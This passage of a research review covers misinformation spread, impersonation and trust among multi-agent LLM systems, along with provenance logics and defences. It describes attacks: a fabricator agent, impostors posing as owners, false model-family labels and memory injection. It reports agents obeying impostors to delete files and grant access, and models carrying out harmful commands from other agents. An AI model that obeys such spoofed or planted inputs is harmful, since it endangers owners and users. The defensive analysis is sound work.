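| Messages only | 28% |
| Messages and memory | 30% |
| Web search only | 85% |
| All three | 84% |

Search clearly mattered most. The figure for memory alone is weak evidence about persistence, because agents without messages or search never saw the fabricator's material, so they had nothing false to remember. A better test would remove the articles after the agents had read them.

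Honest agents also contributed little to the spread. When they published nothing, acceptance fell only from 84 to 83 per cent. The fabricator's own articles were enough to keep acceptance high, whereas in the turnip experiments the lie reached later statements through honest agents.

Yu and colleagues then tried four countermeasures on Qwen3-8B. They applied the first two from the start and the other two only after the fabricator had withdrawn.

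| Countermeasure | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 80% |
| "Official" label on the original web pages | 83% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent | 28% |

The official label could hardly help, because the labelled pages did not mention the invented things. The two corrections worked better because they addressed the claim directly, but somebody first has to know that the claim is false. Sending a correction to everyone also relies on the agents' trust in the platform, which an attacker could exploit by taking control of the broadcasts. The researchers tested the countermeasures only on Qwen3-8B, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in stronger models.

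### Impostors

Impersonation can succeed even if an agent checks identities some of the time. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an attacker took the name of an agent's owner on a chat service. The agent detected the impostor in the channel where it already knew the owner's account, but it accepted the false identity in a different channel and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over administrative access.

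A false label can also change which agent gets the work. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied orchestrators, agents that assign tasks to subagents and decide whose advice to follow. Each orchestrator had four subagents, one with a hidden harmful goal. A label could show whether a subagent belonged to the orchestrator's own model family.

The orchestrators obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9 per cent of tasks with truthful family labels and 74.6 per cent with reversed labels. The difference in final actions was smaller. The harmful response determined the action taken in 18 per cent of tasks with truthful labels and 25 per cent with reversed ones. Mao and colleagues attribute these changes to the labels, but in their worked examples the models behind the subagents change along with the label, so the models may explain some of the difference.

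Even when another subagent contradicted the harmful advice with evidence, the orchestrators still acted on the advice in 72 per cent of cases on average. The tests covered 16 combinations of model and software, with models including GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, and results for individual combinations ranged from 48 to 100 per cent.

In tests with MiniMax-M3, proving that the labels were genuine increased the final harm under all three software frameworks, though only slightly under one. Mao and colleagues think the proof made the labels more credible. The proof also does not establish the other two assumptions, because a subagent can be the model it appears to be and still have a harmful goal.

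### Do models trust other agents more than users?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would carry out harmful commands that reached them by different routes. All 18 models complied when the commands came from another agent, 17 when they came directly from a user, and 15 when they came from a retrieved document.

These percentages correspond to 18, 17 and 15 models. Only one model refused the user but obeyed the other agent, so the study is weak evidence that models especially trust other agents. It is much stronger evidence that these models obeyed almost anyone. The models were the leading ones of July 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them.

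An agent's role may matter more than its being an agent. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents in a low-status role were more likely than those in a high-status role to comply with another agent's unsafe requests. This suggests an attacker could gain influence by posing as a superior.

Citing a source can have a similar effect. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared wrong answers endorsed by a cited source with the same answers endorsed by the user. The source had more influence on most of the models tested. The exceptions were OLMo-2, which responded similarly to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was no more likely to give the wrong answer with either endorsement. A cited source is not another agent, but agents often cite sources when they pass on a claim.

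Some models deferred less to other AIs than to users on moral questions. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models about 78 moral dilemmas. They then showed each model a position it had not chosen and presented it as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. The table shows how often three older models came to favour that position over their original choice.

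| Model | Attributed to the model itself | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

In the five newer models, the gap between the model itself and another AI narrowed to between 5 and 27 points. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, and a model can change its opinion without carrying out a command, so these results are compatible with models obeying other agents at work. They also suggest that an impostor can pose as the agent itself. An attacker who can write to an agent's memory can present a false claim as the agent's own earlier conclusion.

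## Safeguards that keep a claim attached to its source

A planner that stores only "the bridge is open" cannot later tell whether it inferred this, heard it from the scout, or read it in a note that an attacker left in its memory. If it first stores the claim as "the scout reported that the bridge is open", much as Huang recommended, it keeps a record of the source and can later decide, and reconsider, whether to believe that the bridge is open.

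### Filing a report before believing it

In *From Signed Information to Belief in Multi-Agent Systems*, Perrussel, Lorini and Thévenin developed a logic for receivers that work this way. Its main operator is Sign_j, where Sign_j φ means that φ is true according to source j. Receiver i records a report from j that φ as B_i Sign_j φ, which does not commit i to φ or imply that j believes φ.

This logic decides which reports become beliefs by ranking their sources, whereas Liau's uses a trust operator. The receiver sorts its sources into tiers by reliability and accepts what the top tier signed. It then works down the tiers, adding whatever is consistent with what it has already accepted. It therefore believes a report that nobody contradicts, even if the source ranks low.

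In Perrussel and colleagues' example, a detective interviews two witnesses to a crash involving a blue, a red and a yellow car. The first says only the blue car was responsible, and the second says only the red car was. If the detective has no preference between them, he believes only that the yellow car was not responsible. If he ranks the first witness higher, he also believes the blue car was responsible.

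The formal rule does not always give such sensible results. Perrussel and colleagues state it as an axiom and as a procedure on possible worlds. The two can give different results, although the paper claims they are equivalent. Suppose the lower-ranked witness adds that it was raining. The axiom makes the detective believe this because nobody denies it, while the procedure discards that witness's whole testimony because part of it conflicts with the higher-ranked witness's. When the witnesses rank equally, the axiom is too strong, because it requires the detective to believe either that the blue car was responsible or that it was not.

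When j tells i that φ, i rules out every world in which j does not sign φ. Nobody else's beliefs change. As in Liau's logic, a source cannot sign both φ and ¬φ. So if the scout says "open" at noon and "closed" at two, the planner has no possible worlds left and believes every statement. Including the time in each statement would avoid this, because "open at noon" and "closed at two" are consistent.

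### When a source turns out to be faulty

Suppose the planner has four beliefs about its route, and engineers then discover that the scout's camera froze hours ago. The logic of signed information has no operation for discrediting a source, but the planner can change its ranking and apply the adoption rule again. It could also leave out the scout's reports altogether.

| The planner's belief | Where it came from | If the planner ranks the scout last | If it excludes the scout |
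|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is open | The scout | Keeps it, because no other source denies it | Drops it |
| If the bridge is open, trucks can reach the depot | A robot with a map | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Trucks can reach the depot | An inference from the two beliefs above | Keeps it | Drops it |
| The north road is clear | The scout and a second scout | Keeps it | Keeps it, on the second scout's report |

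Ranking the scout last changes nothing here. If a water gauge previously ranked below the scout reported that the bridge was closed, the new ranking would make the planner switch to "closed". Excluding the scout leaves the planner with no opinion about the bridge, which is right, because a frozen camera is no evidence either way.

Under the inclusion axiom, B_j φ → B_i φ, the planner must believe that the bridge is open for as long as the scout does. The planner also believes the scout is infallible, so it cannot accept the engineers' finding that the scout is wrong about the bridge.

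If inclusion instead copies the scout's beliefs once and lets the planner change its mind afterward, the planner has four beliefs but no record of which ones came from the scout. It can keep them all, including the error, or drop them all and lose what it learned from the map.

The labels must be kept through each transfer. If a relay robot repeats the scout's report under its own name, the planner will attribute the report to the relay, and excluding the scout will not remove it. Perrussel and colleagues point out that a receiver with labelled reports can ask the sender for the underlying source. This only helps if the sender also recorded that source.

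### Agents that may fail in any way

Computer scientists call an agent "Byzantine" if it may fail in any way, for instance by sending different lies to different agents or by remembering events that never happened. Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that when such agents may be present, no agent can know that an event took place, because even a working agent cannot rule out that a malfunction produced its own records.

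Agents therefore have to reason on the assumption that they are working correctly. Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021), in *Fire!*, define two operators for this:

- **Belief:** B_i φ means K_i(correct_i → φ). Agent i knows that φ is true if i itself is working correctly.
- **Hope:** H_i φ means correct_i → B_i φ. If i is working correctly, then i believes φ in this sense.

This kind of belief differs from belief in KD45. Since an agent can know only what is true, a correct agent never has a false belief. At w2, the scout honestly believes that the bridge is open, but a flood has closed it, so the scout counts as faulty. An agent that learns it is faulty believes everything, because "if I am correct, then φ" is then trivially true for every φ.

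Hope describes what other agents can say about agent i. If i is faulty, H_i φ is true for every φ, so it gives no information about what i believes. A receiver can describe i's beliefs only on the assumption that i is working, because a faulty agent's inputs may be anything.

In *A New Hope*, van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets give axioms for hope that need no special symbol for correctness. An agent i hopes for a contradiction (H_i ⊥) exactly when it is faulty, so ¬H_i ⊥ can replace correct_i. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) adds updates that change whether an agent is faulty. A modeller can use these updates to represent engineers replacing the scout's camera, after which the planner may use the scout's new reports.

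### How many reports are enough

Suppose the scout j sends the planner i the message φ, "the bridge was open at noon". The message includes the time because it may arrive late. According to *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023), the planner can infer only correct_j → B_j φ, which is the hope formula H_j φ. A correct agent's beliefs are true, so the planner can also believe correct_j → φ, meaning that if the scout is working, the bridge was open at noon.

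The condition "if the scout is working" keeps the claim attached to its source. The planner can remove it by collecting more reports. If at most f agents are faulty, f + 1 matching reports from different agents are enough:

1. For each sender j, i believes correct_j → φ.
2. At most f agents are faulty, so i believes that at least one of the f + 1 senders is correct.
3. So i believes φ.

The planner doesn't need to know which sender is correct. Fruzsa and colleagues note that if it has already identified all f faulty agents, a single report from any other agent is enough. Relayed reports count separately only if their chains share no agent, because one faulty agent can corrupt every chain that passes through it.

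Faulty agents may also stay silent, so the planner needs 2f + 1 witnesses to be sure of getting f + 1 reports from working agents. It needs two matching reports and three witnesses for one possible fault, or four reports and seven witnesses for three.

Coordinating actions is harder than forming beliefs. Suppose three robots, at most one of them faulty, travel in a convoy. The working robots must either all turn back or all continue, and they may turn back only if a working robot saw a barrier. Robots 1 and 2 see a barrier and tell everyone. Robot 3, which is faulty, tells robot 2 that it saw the barrier too, but doesn't tell robot 1.

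Robot 2 now has three reports, including its own, so it can be sure that every working robot will eventually receive at least two and believe that there is a barrier. Robot 1 has only its own observation and robot 2's report. As far as robot 1 knows, robot 2 may be faulty and may never have written to robot 3, which would leave a working robot 3 with just one report. If the rule is that a robot turns back once it is sure that every working robot will believe in the barrier, robot 2 turns back and robot 1 drives on.

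Fruzsa and colleagues adapted this kind of case from a standard problem in distributed computing. They prove that the robots need "eventual common hope", which means that each working robot must eventually believe that there was a barrier, that every other working robot will eventually believe this, and so on. In any system of at least 3f + 1 agents that solves the problem, the first of these conditions implies all the others, so the convoy would need a fourth robot.

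### Messages that depend on who sent them

The hope operator treats a message as either literally what the sender believes or worthless. The later "creed" operator covers several types of sender, whose messages may mean different things, as when some machines run a new version of the software and others still run the old one during an update.

Suppose scouts with the old software send "clear" when they see no barrier, while those with the new software send it only after crossing the bridge. If the planner receives "clear" from a scout whose version it does not know, it can take the message to mean, roughly, that if the scout has the old software, it believes there is no barrier in sight, and if it has the new software, it believes it has crossed the bridge. Hope is the special case with two types of agents: correct ones, which mean what they send, and faulty ones, whose messages mean nothing.

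If the planner trusts both types, it can believe anything that both interpretations imply, such as that no barrier blocked the scout's view. It has to learn the scout's version before it can conclude that anyone has crossed. A receiver that trusts a source's completeness can also learn from what the source left out.

### Revising trust from a source's record

A fixed ranking or a fixed number of possible faults does not reflect how a source has performed. Yasser and Ismail argue in *On the Joint Revision of Belief and Trust* that a receiver should revise its beliefs and its trust in its sources together. Their receiver records who told it what, how strongly it believes each claim it accepts, and how much it trusts each source on each topic.

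Suppose the planner trusts a new survey drone highly, and the drone reports that the bridge is closed. The planner gives up the scout's claim that the bridge is open, and may also trust the scout less. It may then give up the scout's report that the north road is clear, even though nothing contradicts that report. Classical theories of belief revision rule out this step because they require an agent to give up as little as possible. Yasser and Ismail consider it reasonable, and most people who found one bad entry in a database would also doubt the other entries.

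A confirmed report can likewise increase trust in its source and in the source's other reports. Each change in trust may lead to further changes in belief, and Yasser and Ismail acknowledge that this could continue indefinitely. They track these effects with a graph that links sources to their claims, claims to the conclusions they help prove, and claims back to their sources. A new report may change a belief, or trust in a source, only if the graph connects that belief or source to the report or its negation.

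Yasser and Ismail do not say how much trust should change, and they do not always say whether it should rise or fall. In one of their examples, Jordan tells an agent P and then Q. Nour, whom the agent trusts more, later tells it S. The agent already believes that S implies P and that Q implies ¬S, so Nour's report confirms P and refutes Q. Whether Jordan deserves more trust or less depends on how the agent weighs the confirmation against the refutation. They therefore offer eight conditions that any method should meet, but no method that others could test.

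One condition prevents a source from gaining trust by repeating itself. When j reports φ, the receiver may trust j more only if the receiver already has evidence for φ that does not depend on j. But the condition counts a belief with no recorded source as independent. Suppose the scout reports that the bridge is open, and the planner believes the report but later deletes the record of who made it. When the scout repeats the report, the planner's belief counts as independent evidence, and the planner may trust the scout more. Deleting old records to save space can therefore bring back the double counting that the records should prevent.

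### Auditing belief updates in language-model systems

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed applying similar checks to language-model agents. Their system keeps each belief as an entry outside the model. The entry records how strongly the agent holds the belief, how uncertain it is, the evidence, how reliable the source is, and how open the belief is to manipulation. An update then goes through three stages:

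1. **Propose.** A language model reads the incoming message and extracts the claim, the passages that support it and the change it would make to the agent's beliefs.
2. **Verify.** The software checks who sent the message, when, with what signature, and which documents, tools or memories it came from. It traces sources back to their origins, and sources with the same origin share one entry as evidence. If information is missing or contradictory, the update needs further verification before it can make an important lasting change.
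3. **Commit.** The software accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it, and records the decision. While it holds a change, the agent cannot act on it or pass it on.

The largest change it allows in the strength of a belief is

B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r),

where η sets the scale, Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, and r measures signs of pressure such as urgency or emotional language. Suppose η is 1, Q is 0.8 and u is 0.5. A calm message can change the strength of the belief by up to 0.4, but one with r = 0.75 can change it by only 0.1.

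The factor 1 − u seems to work in the wrong direction. An agent that is unsure about a bridge should learn faster from a good report than one that is already confident, but under this formula an agent with maximum uncertainty (u = 1) cannot change the strength of its belief at all.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype. In the test most relevant to provenance, a GPT-4o-mini agent received updates over four rounds. Some attacks made one origin look like several or repeated a claim from the same origin. Others changed a claim gradually through a trusted source or built up more confidence than the evidence justified.

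| Defence | Unsafe updates stored, out of 240 | Legitimate updates blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified origins | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier that uses provenance | 20 | 10 |
| The full system without its checks on shared origins and accumulated changes | 74 | 0 |
| The full system | 0 | 0 |

The two checks removed in the fourth row provided all the protection here, since without them the system did no better than no defence. Li and colleagues removed both at once, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The attacks were also the kinds these checks look for, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model. In a different test, with 400 attacks on an agent's tools and memory, the system stopped every attack, but so did a simple list of trusted tools.

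These results are encouraging for a prototype, but they come from its designers and depend on accurate records. Li and colleagues leave forged provenance, corrupted registries and attacks on the stored beliefs for later tests.

### What the records cost

The receiver has to store every report, whether or not it believes it, along with the links between its beliefs. The links need little space. Suppose a route has ten sections, and two scouts separately report that each section is clear. Twenty links connect the reports to the sections. But there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to choose one report per section, and each would justify believing that the whole route is clear. A system that lists every justification therefore soon runs out of space.

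Waiting for confirmation takes time. If one agent may be faulty, the planner needs a second report before it can believe that a flood has closed the bridge, even if the only scout nearby is working perfectly. If messages can arrive arbitrarily late, the planner cannot tell whether a second report is still coming. A designer may reasonably let the planner stop the trucks after one warning but require two reports before sending them across.

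Strict checks also reject useful material. Li and colleagues tested their system on 1,013 deceptive requests to a model that handles images and text, and on the same number of harmless ones. Without a defence, the model gave unsafe responses to 68 per cent of the deceptive requests. With fixed settings, the system reduced this to 8 per cent and blocked 2.5 per cent of the harmless requests. A language model that judged each case without the rest of the system reduced it to 4 per cent, but blocked 25 per cent of the harmless requests.

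They then adjusted the system's threshold on half of the harmless cases and measured its errors on the other half:

| Harmless cases the designer is willing to block | Harmless cases blocked in the other half | Unsafe responses let through |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 0% | 68% |
| Up to 5% | 3% | 7% |
| Up to 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Up to 25% | 19% | 2% |

The defence had no effect with the smallest allowance. The percentages are also approximate, because another language model classified the responses as safe or unsafe. A second automatic judge gave the same classification in about 82 per cent of the cases compared.

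The records can create a privacy risk too. To detect manipulation, Li and colleagues' system scores how susceptible a belief is to it. They warn that these scores could reveal how easily someone could change a user's mind, which would help a manipulator. They suggest restricting access to the records and deleting them soon, but early deletion makes it harder to trace a belief whose source later turns out to be faulty.

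### One origin behind many sources

A signature shows who made a claim, not whether it is true. It identifies only the last signer unless each agent in the chain records where it got the claim. Suppose ten news sites publish articles based on one false press release. If the articles cite the release, the planner can trace all ten to it and treat them as one piece of evidence. If they don't, the planner will find ten valid signatures from ten real publishers and no sign that they share a source.

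Agents can also make the same mistake without copying from each other. He and Yu (2026) point out in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that agents may share a model, training data, instructions, tools or search results, so they may all follow the protocol and still endorse the same false claim. The usual limit f covers only agents that break the protocol, so f + 1 matching reports no longer guarantee that one of them is right.

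He and Yu therefore add a second limit, e, on how many of the other agents will endorse the same false claim. This limit holds only with a stated level of confidence. A receiver then needs f + e + 1 matching reports. Suppose at most one of seven agents is Byzantine, and four of the others use the same model and search the same document store, so one false page could mislead all four. If nothing else misleads the remaining agents, e is 4, and the planner needs six matching reports instead of two.

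Adding three more agents with the same model and document store would raise e to 7 and the number of reports needed to 9. Giving some of the agents a different model and different documents could lower e. The planner can use provenance records to identify agents that share a model or a document store, but it still has to estimate e from how often those agents have been wrong together.
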